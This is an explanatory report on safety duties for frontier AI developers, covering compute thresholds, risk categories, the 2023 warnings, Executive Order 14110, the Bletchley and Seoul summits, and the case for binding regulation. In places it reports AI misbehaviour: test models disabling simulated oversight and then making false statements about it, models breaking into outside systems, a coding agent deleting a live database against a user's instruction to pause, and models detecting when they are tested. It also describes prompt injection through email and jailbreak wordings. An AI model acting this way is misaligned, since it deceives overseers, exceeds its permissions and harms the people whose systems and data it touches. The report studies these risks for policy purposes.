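# Regulating foundation models: safety duties for frontier developers and the place of long-term risk

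## Foundation models, frontier developers and kinds of AI risk

Regulating foundation models means placing safety duties on the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Lawmakers have argued since 2023 over whether these companies should have such duties, and the European Union and several US states now impose some. Much of the argument is about whether the law should address harms that AI systems already cause, such as fraud, discrimination and sexual deepfakes, or disasters that more capable systems might cause later.

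A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They rejected "general-purpose model" because it hides the fact that such a model is unfinished and needs adapting before it does any particular job. EU lawmakers chose "general-purpose AI model", which means roughly the same thing as "foundation model".

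A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, and a deployer is a company that builds products on them. One firm can be both. OpenAI, for example, makes the model GPT-5 and the product ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. This example comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park.

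### One model, many products

Training starts with a task that needs no human labelling, such as predicting a missing word in a sentence. The developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text, images or other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the model predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task. The developer then refines the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer.

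Some developers then let anyone download the model's weights. Others keep the weights and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send the model requests and receive answers. A retailer can therefore build a customer-service chatbot without its own AI laboratory, by writing instructions in ordinary language and connecting the model to its order database.

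Cost is another reason for products to share a model. Building a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) notes that a developer can recover such sums only if people use the model repeatedly. Thousands of products in healthcare, finance, education and elsewhere can therefore end up relying on one model. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2021 that a defect in a foundation model passes to everything that people adapt from it.

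That inheritance is the main reason to put duties on the developer. If a model can give a novice useful help with making a pathogen more dangerous, every product that runs on it may carry the same ability. A deployer can at best filter its own product, while the developer can change the training data, the post-training or the safeguards once for every product. But a duty on the developer would do little for patients if a hospital connects the same model to their records and lets it turn down referrals without a doctor's review. The hospital chose the use, the permissions and the lack of supervision, and the developer may not even know about them.

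Bommasani and colleagues accept the general point behind the hospital case, that it is easier to reason about the effects of a specific system on specific users than about a model that others may adapt in unforeseen ways. Bengio and colleagues add that the use of a single model across many sectors makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult, and they treat who is best placed to reduce which risk as an open question. Deployers also depend on developers for information. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this as a reason for the documentation that developers must provide under the EU's AI Act, since companies further along the chain need to understand a model before they can build on it and meet their own obligations.

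Duties on developers do not settle what deployers owe, or vice versa. Kontosis, in *Beyond Training* (2026), criticises the AI Act for burdening developers while leaving accountability for harms at the deployment stage largely unresolved. Some dangers also arise before there is any deployer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) records that OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed cases in 2026 in which models under test got into outside computer systems and affected them. No customer had built a product in these cases, so a law covering only deployers would not have applied to anyone.

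### Estimating training compute

Most laws that distinguish frontier models from others do so by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes this measure as useful because models have grown more capable as training runs have grown larger. Developers can also estimate training compute before training ends, whereas capability is hard to estimate that early.

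For a large language model of the standard design, the European Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as many, which adds four.

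Take a model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data:

C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The word "active" matters because some models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, P counts only the parameters that a single token uses. *Thomson* (2026), written by the developers of a much smaller model, notes this when applying the EU method. If the example model had 2 trillion parameters in total, using that number in the formula would give 4.8 × 10^26, four times the correct figure.

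A developer can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds each ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. With the Commission's figures for an H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second at peak, half of that achieved), the example run takes about 67 million chip-hours, or 50,000 chips for eight weeks.

The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent in this estimate, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP. That whole range is far above 10^25, the threshold above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. But the range includes 10^26, so it would be unclear whether a law with that threshold covered the model. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation, is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26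 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, which would put the example model slightly less than a year behind Grok 4.

The choice of which compute to include in the total is partly a convention. The Commission counts the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data, including samples it throws away, but leaves out safety testing and failed experiments. It also leaves out the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate (distillation), so a distilled model can be more capable than one would expect from its total. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when answering questions, to which Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", and one of the disputes over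 SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, was whether it is good enough for a legal threshold.

### Three distinctions

People who argue about AI risk often sort it into "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that these labels combine four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, when its effects will occur, and how certain and how severe those effects are. Someone who dismisses a "long-term" worry may mean that the technology is far off or that the evidence is thin, and those claims need different answers.

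One distinction is between present and future harm. Among the harms AI systems already cause, Bengio and colleagues list scams, blackmail, intimate images made without consent, invented precedents in legal briefs and medical misdiagnoses. They note that there is still little systematic data on how common such harms are. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gives a rough idea of the trend. Qiao and colleagues report that it listed about 2,700 media-reported incidents and hazards for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than that for the first eight months of 2026. The count depends on press coverage, so it doesn't measure how fast the harms themselves are growing. Present systems can also have lasting effects, which fit neither category. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality.

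Risks also differ in severity. Catastrophic risk means mass casualties or very large damage, and several US laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Existential risk means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "Moderate" refers to the severity of a single event, and many moderate events can add up to enormous harm. In this report, long-term risk means catastrophic or existential risk that people expect mainly from more capable future systems, however soon those may come.

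The third distinction is between misuse, where a person deliberately uses a model to help cause harm, and loss of control, where an AI system acts outside its developer's control and nobody can readily correct or stop it. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for severe cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Their three conditions for it are sufficient capability, a tendency to use that capability against human intentions, and a setting that gives the system the access and permissions to do damage.

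Misuse and loss of control call for different remedies. To prevent misuse, a developer can train the model to refuse, screen customers and watch for suspicious requests, but few of these measures help if the model's own behaviour is the problem. The two categories can overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to escape control. Many failures also fit neither category. Qiao and colleagues cite a malfunction from July 2025, well short of loss of control, in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes.

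Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some find even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, but agents still lost their way on long tasks. That limitation has since become less reassuring. Qiao and colleagues chart the length of tasks that agents can complete, and the estimates are now long enough that they repeat a warning from the evaluation group METR that those beyond 16 hours are highly uncertain. Qiao and colleagues still call real-world exposure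 to catastrophic risk limited, though they add that "actual harms are emerging".

Extreme risks can also be near-term. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Such an attack would be an extreme case of misuse, and it might need no AI beyond what already exists. Cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids could be another near-term extreme risk. Qiao and colleagues report that frontier models have carried out multi-step attacks on their own against test networks without active defences, but have not yet completed an attack on a well-defended target. Qiao and colleagues therefore judge urgency and potential consequences separately. For a wave of frauds, which is urgent but local in each case, they put quick reporting and containment first. Where harm is both urgent and hard to reverse,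 they want dangerous-capability tests before deployment.

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, largely because future people could vastly outnumber those alive today. Someone who rejects this view and cares only about people alive today still has enough reason to prevent extinction, because it would kill all of them.

### The possible duties

A government that wants to act on these risks can choose among duties of very different force. In rising order:

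1. Publish a safety framework: the developer makes public a written account of how it assesses, limits and decides about severe risks from its models.
2. Evaluate: the developer tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon.
3. Report incidents: the developer tells the authorities when a model has failed, or someone has misused it, in a way that caused or could have caused harm.
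4. Submit to audit: an outside body checks the developer's models, or its compliance with its own safety framework.
5. Obtain a licence: the developer may not train or release a model without prior government approval.
6. Bear liability: the developer pays for harm that its models cause.

The lower rungs resemble what companies already do voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but found little evidence on how well such practices work, partly because so few incidents are reported. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, so evaluations can miss dangerous abilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach that combines company disclosure with outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

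Licensing would change the developer's position far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set compute limits. Of these four, Miotti's and Aguirre's would require a licence or monitoring for a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, while Al Ramiah's and Scher's would make it illegal.

Liability fits awkwardly at the top because it requires no permission or paperwork and applies only after harm occurs, though the damages have no natural ceiling. It works best for present harms, where a victim can sue and a company can pay, but Bengio and colleagues warn that responsibility becomes hard to trace once several AI agents interact. It is weaker for catastrophes, because the damage could exceed the developer's total assets.

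## The warnings of 2023 and the first government responses

In the spring of 2023, two open letters and a Senate hearing brought severe AI risk to lawmakers' attention. Over the following year, the White House and two international summits responded with official texts, parts of which are worded much like the warnings. The most important response, a US executive order, lasted less than fifteen months.

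### Two letters and a hearing

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter has 31,810 signatures. An institute newsletter named the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among the signatories.

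The signatories asked whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda and take over even the fulfilling jobs. They also raised the prospect of "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace us, which is what people mostly remember about the letter. A footnote cites both Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of large language models.

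No laboratory paused. The signatories had also asked for new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and of "large pools of computational capability", watermarks for synthetic media, audits, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Several of these requests were more successful than the request for a pause, and tracking and watermarking both appeared in a presidential order seven months later.

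On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He also wanted developers to test models before release and publish the results. The written testimony leaves open how anyone would measure the threshold. Most of it is about OpenAI's work on privacy, children's safety, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs. In the hearing itself Altman went further. He would create a new agency that could also take a licence away, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. (The next section takes up the reasoning for licensing.)

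Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, opened the hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading a speech written by ChatGPT (Hendrix, 2023). He then listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and impersonation fraud as harms "we've seen" already, and called the loss of jobs "perhaps the biggest nightmare". Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or like the atom bomb. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed Altman's approach and asked Congress to write rules for particular uses of AI rather than "regulating the technology itself". This would have put most of the burden on deployers.

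Even so, senators of both parties, including Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker, supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Regulators had less need to wait for such an agency before acting on present harms. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the hearing that US agencies had already promised to act against AI products that broke existing civil rights and consumer protection laws.

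The shortest of the warnings, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed on 30 May. It is a single sentence stating that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Bill Gates, several Chinese professors and one member of Congress, Ted Lieu.

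The one-sentence statement contains no proposal. Its organisers said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to publicise how many experts shared that concern. Leaving out policy made the statement easy to sign, but it also meant that signing did not commit anyone to supporting a law. A year later Lieu, by then co-chair of a House task force on AI, said that being scared of frontier models was not enough for him to legislate, and that he would need to know what threat or harm a law would stop.

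### The White House commitments

The White House had begun its own work before the extinction statement. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed published the week of the executive order, describes a May meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic. Officials told them to come back in a month with ideas for rules. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a document they might accept.

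Seven companies agreed to the White House's AI safeguards on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the areas to be tested as misuse, "societal risks" and national security dangers such as biological and cyber threats. The companies also promised to make AI-manipulated media easy to identify, strengthen protections for privacy and children, and keep their models from promoting discrimination.

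The commitments applied to generative models more powerful than the industry frontier of the time, as the legal news site JD Supra noted. This threshold resembles the pause letter's "more powerful than GPT-4" and suits a concern with future models, but it did little about harm from models already on the market. The commitments were also not binding. Some critics called them toothless, and officials replied that this was what they could achieve in a month.

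### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It turned some of the companies' promises into a legal duty to report.

The duty applied to developers of a "dual-use foundation model". Biden defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. His three examples were a model that could make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, one that could enable powerful cyberattacks, and one that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model met the definition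 even if it had safeguards against misuse.

Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to improve them.

Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance on testing, the third item included any tests a company had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The order did not require a company to pass any of these tests, so a developer could report an alarming result and still release the model.

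Under the order's interim threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level that no known model had yet reached, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre also had to report. That capacity is equal to about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed, and a cluster running at that rate would reach the 10^26 threshold in just under twelve days. The example run in the previous section, on 50,000 chips for eight weeks, would have passed the model threshold on a cluster too small to require reporting.

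These two triggers, one for models and one for clusters, match the pause letter's request to track capable systems and pools of computing power. This resemblance does not prove that anyone in the White House worked from the letter, since the same researchers could have influenced both documents.

An executive order must rest on powers the president already has under the Constitution or a statute. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a research centre critical of much regulation, describes as a Cold War law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. The duty's stated purpose was accordingly to ensure the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. Biden could therefore issue the order without a vote in Congress, and a later president could revoke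 it the same way.

The wording on human control and self-replication is the clearest trace of the warnings about loss of control. The order's statement of purpose, however, mentions neither extinction nor catastrophe. It begins with fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, goes on to displaced workers and weaker competition, and ends with national security. The Mercatus Center saw the whole order as a response to "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses. Provisions on those subjects do take up much of the text:

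| Subject | What the order contained | Who had to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier models | Reports on training, security and test results | Developers |
| Workplaces | Best practices for employers; guidance on pay for workers whom AI monitors | Secretary of Labor |
| Hiring | Guidance for federal contractors on discrimination | Secretary of Labor |
| Housing | Guidance on tenant screening and advertising | Secretary of Housing and Urban Development |
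| Public benefits | A plan covering unjust denials and appeals to a human | Secretary of Health and Human Services |
| Criminal justice | A report on uses such as sentencing, parole and predictive policing | Attorney General |
| Fraud and privacy | Encouragement to consider using existing powers | Independent regulators |

Only the first of these provisions put a new duty directly on companies. The others told officials to write something, or merely encouraged them to act. But statutes on civil rights, wages and consumer protection already bound employers, landlords and lenders, and the order restated that these laws still applied when they used new technology. No comparable statute required a developer to tell anyone about a dangerous model, so the new duty is weak evidence that Biden took frontier risk more seriously. Still, more guidance was only a modest gain for people who thought that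 agencies were enforcing the older statutes too weakly.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, in the same week as the order. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) lists 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union.

The Bletchley Declaration is closer in wording to the warnings than the US executive order is. The governments that signed it saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. Besides misuse, they named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people want. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they did not mention extinction.

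The declaration also covers human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. The governments called these issues "critically important" and welcomed work on them already under way in other international forums. The declaration's own agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risk and develop national policies in response. The declaration mentions employment only in a list of areas of daily life where people already use AI. The governments assigned developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans, but imposed no duty on them. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, joined ten AI companies and company divisions in a separate statement, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023).

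Companies made more specific promises at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Under the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen of them, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish safety frameworks. According to the government's accompanying press release, each framework would describe when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it. A company that could not keep a risk below that threshold would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

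That last promise came closer to the pause letter than anything else in these texts. The letter's signatories had wanted every laboratory to stop at the same point, with outside experts overseeing the protocols, whereas in Seoul each company could choose its own stopping point, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judge whether it had reached it. Bengio welcomed the pledge but said, in a comment quoted by Tech Monitor, that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". The pledge did little to address present harms, since a biased hiring tool or a voice-cloning scam would rarely be the kind of severe risk that makes a company abandon a model.

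### What influenced the officials

Some reporters and politicians have argued that a network of wealthy donors put long-term risk on the US government's agenda. Their accounts focus on Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises a Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow, as did Senator Blumenthal, who had by then announced plans for AI licensing. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Excerpts from the Politico report in The Living Library trace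 the programme to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay for such fellows.

Most of the evidence on the executive order concerns the RAND Corporation, a think tank. Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* (2023) reproduces Politico's summary, which put RAND's income from Open Philanthropy that year at more than $15 million and called its researchers "a driving force" behind the reporting requirements. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports a milder claim by RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive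 action expected the following week. This is close to first-hand evidence that RAND had a part in the order. But "informed" doesn't show how large that part was, and the head of a think tank has reason to tell staff that their work matters. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND's reply that it exists to conduct research and share it.

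Matheny had earlier worked in the White House, where he hired Ben Buchanan, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, to help with AI policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on government records of the hiring. Open Philanthropy had given the Georgetown centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. The records show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary. The newspaper credits Buchanan mainly with the controls on chip exports to China, a separate policy from duties on developers. Buchanan said that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper cautions that donors often choose to support people who already agree with them.

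Reed, who led the work on the order, gave other reasons for it. That spring he had met Tristan Harris and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against manipulative social media. They argued that society had lost its first battle with AI, over social media, and that new tools would soon copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed said the meeting strengthened his belief that AI could shake the foundations of American life. "Voice cloning is one thing that keeps me up at night," he told the profile's writer. He said the White House did worry about home-made biological weapons, but "we're just as worried about what scammers can do". Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office, remembered Reed as particularly committed to keeping algorithms from worsening discrimination.

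An official in Reed's position would naturally prefer this account to one in which donors set the agenda, but it fits his record, which goes back well before ChatGPT and includes work on California's 2018 privacy law. It also suggests a different advocacy channel, since Reed himself had helped set up the Center for Humane Technology.

The claim that the donors' money changed the order's contents is an inference. It is most plausible for the reporting duty, which covers self-replication and the location of computing clusters. A fear of phone scams does not lead anyone to ask about those topics, so specialists must have supplied the ideas. But no published draft shows which clauses RAND wrote, if any, and the sections on workers, tenants and benefit claimants make it hard to believe that one network controlled the document. A later section examines the critics' further charge that the fellows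 would divert Congress from more immediate rules.

### The reversal of 2025

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The repeal removed the basis for the reporting duty along with the instructions on discrimination, housing and work, so addressing both kinds of harm in one document had protected neither set of provisions. Three days later, Trump signed a new order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In December, he described the aim of AI policy as "national and economic security and dominance across many domains" in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

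Altman's position changed as well. At a Senate hearing on 8 May 2025, he and three other technology executives urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). Altman said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", according to an account quoted by the blogger thezvi in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023. The blogger guessed that Altman was representing OpenAI's business and matching the mood in Washington, but nobody has shown what his motive was.

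Governments also dropped "safety" from official names, starting before Trump returned to office. The Seoul announcement of May 2024 called the next meeting, in France, the "AI Action Summit". In February 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

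The companies' pledges outlasted the order because they were not legally binding, so a new president had nothing to revoke. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that an order Trump signed in 2026 includes tasks similar to some of those in the earlier order. The 2026 order relies on voluntary oversight and does not require licensing.

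## The argument for binding duties on developers

The companies' pledges left each developer to judge its own compliance. Anyone arguing for binding duties has to explain why that isn't enough, even with pressure from customers and the threat of ordinary lawsuits. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made this case in detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, two months after Altman suggested licensing to the Senate. Some of the 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and others at universities and think tanks. Not all of them endorsed every claim.

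They defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples included a model that lets a non-expert make a new biological weapon and one that evades human control through deception. They thought no model then in use had such abilities, so their argument was about the models to come. By 2025 some developers could no longer rule out the biological danger in their own models.

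### Why frontier models are hard to regulate

Models gain skills that nobody planned. As developers add computing power, a model's average error falls smoothly, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can appear abruptly, though some researchers dispute that these jumps are real. Users also find new abilities after release, for instance by asking a model to reason step by step or connecting it to a search engine. Anderljung and colleagues call this the unexpected capabilities problem. Because of it, they think rules for particular sectors, such as policing or power grids, will miss some of the danger, since a criminal whom no sector regulator supervises could get access to a harmful skill.

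Developers also can't reliably stop a released model from doing harm, which is called the deployment safety problem. Users find wordings that get around a model's refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading the inbox sends out its owner's private data. Harmful uses also often depend on skills that have harmless uses. A model that writes good advertising copy can also write propaganda, and the developer can't tell during training which a future user will want.

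The proliferation problem is that models spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, which meant that many more people could misuse such a model than build one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Thieves can also take a model before its release. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation has to begin during development, because once copies of a model are circulating, its developer can't do much about a dangerous skill it discovers.

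### Standards, visibility and compliance

The proposed regime has three parts. Experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives would write safety standards, which could later become law. Disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection would let regulators see how models are developed. Measures to secure compliance would start with voluntary certification and move on to a supervisory authority that could publish violations, impose fines or bar a company from the market.

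The strictest mechanism is licensing. A licence to deploy a model would work like the approval of a new drug. Licences to develop are less common, but the United States requires special certification for test flights of experimental aircraft and requires laboratories to register before they handle certain dangerous pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues would use licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods seem inadequate. They thought licensing could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023.

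As a first set of standards, developers would assess a model's dangerous capabilities and how reliably it does what people intend. Outside experts would test it too, with enough access and time to do the job properly. The results would then decide how the developer could release the model:

| Finding | Example | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school-level biology questions | No extra restrictions |
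| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that can digest the biology literature but has no new insights | Close monitoring, perhaps for a year, and limits on sharing the weights |
| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Customer checks, banned uses and tested safeguards |
| Severe risk that safeguards can't contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release, and possibly deletion |

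A capability counts as dangerous only if it adds to what people could do anyway. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. After release, the developer would repeat the assessment in a lighter form at regular intervals, such as every three months, and tighten the restrictions if the result changed.

The regime needs a rule for which models it covers, and Anderljung and colleagues weren't satisfied with any of their options. One was a threshold of 10^26 operations, the number that Biden's executive order used three months later. They pointed out that better algorithms would make models below any fixed threshold more dangerous over time, and suggested a threshold that falls according to a formula.

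They also wrote that the risks of current AI systems "should be urgently addressed", and saw frontier regulation as an addition to that work. Disclosure rules could help with both kinds of risk, but a licence requirement for the largest models would do nothing about a small, biased tenant-screening program.

### The demands of 2024

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made stronger demands in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. The 25 authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell. They wrote openly about extinction as a possible result of losing control of autonomous systems, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had argued from public safety.

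Bengio and colleagues wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. Under their proposals, external auditors would have access to a model's internal workings from the start of development, and could retrain it to see what capabilities it might gain. Governments would register frontier systems and monitor the use of supercomputers.

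Bengio and colleagues' most demanding proposal would put the burden of proof on developers, because current tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. The developer of a frontier model would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that its plans keep the risk within limits the government has set. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. For exceptionally capable future systems, Bengio and colleagues also want governments to be ready to license development, halt it, or require security that could withstand another state's hackers.

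Many of these requirements would take effect only when AI reached particular capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. People who expect slow progress could accept strict rules more easily on these terms, since they think the rules will never apply. Bengio and colleagues wrote that addressing future risks or present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, was "not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar causes and remedies.

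### The economic argument

A more general argument for binding duties comes from economics, and it applies even to a developer that is neither reckless nor ignorant. The argument has four steps.

1. **Most of the harm falls on outsiders.** If a terrorist group uses a model to build a weapon, the victims will mostly be people who never dealt with the developer. Economists call this a negative externality, and Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, treats it as the core problem of frontier AI. Markets do better when a product hurts its own buyers, since the buyers can leave. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that they provide much less discipline for catastrophes that strike third parties.

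2. **Outsiders can't see the risk.** Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, describe how the checking of safety claims is left largely to the companies and the evaluators they hire. The secrecy also makes it harder to win compensation afterwards. "Victims can't prove what they can't see" is how the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill for US legislators, puts it.

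3. **Competition punishes caution.** A developer that spends six months on extra tests gives its rivals six months. Safety research is also expensive, and competitors can often use the results for free. A company might therefore sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still not follow that rule alone.

4. **A firm can't pay more than it has.** Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if its possible liabilities exceed its assets. The legal scholar Steven Shavell's point, as *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) explains it, is that such a firm will disregard any liability beyond what it owns. That paper is about start-ups selling automated legal help, so the problem isn't confined to disasters. But it is worst there. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes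 too large for anyone to compensate.

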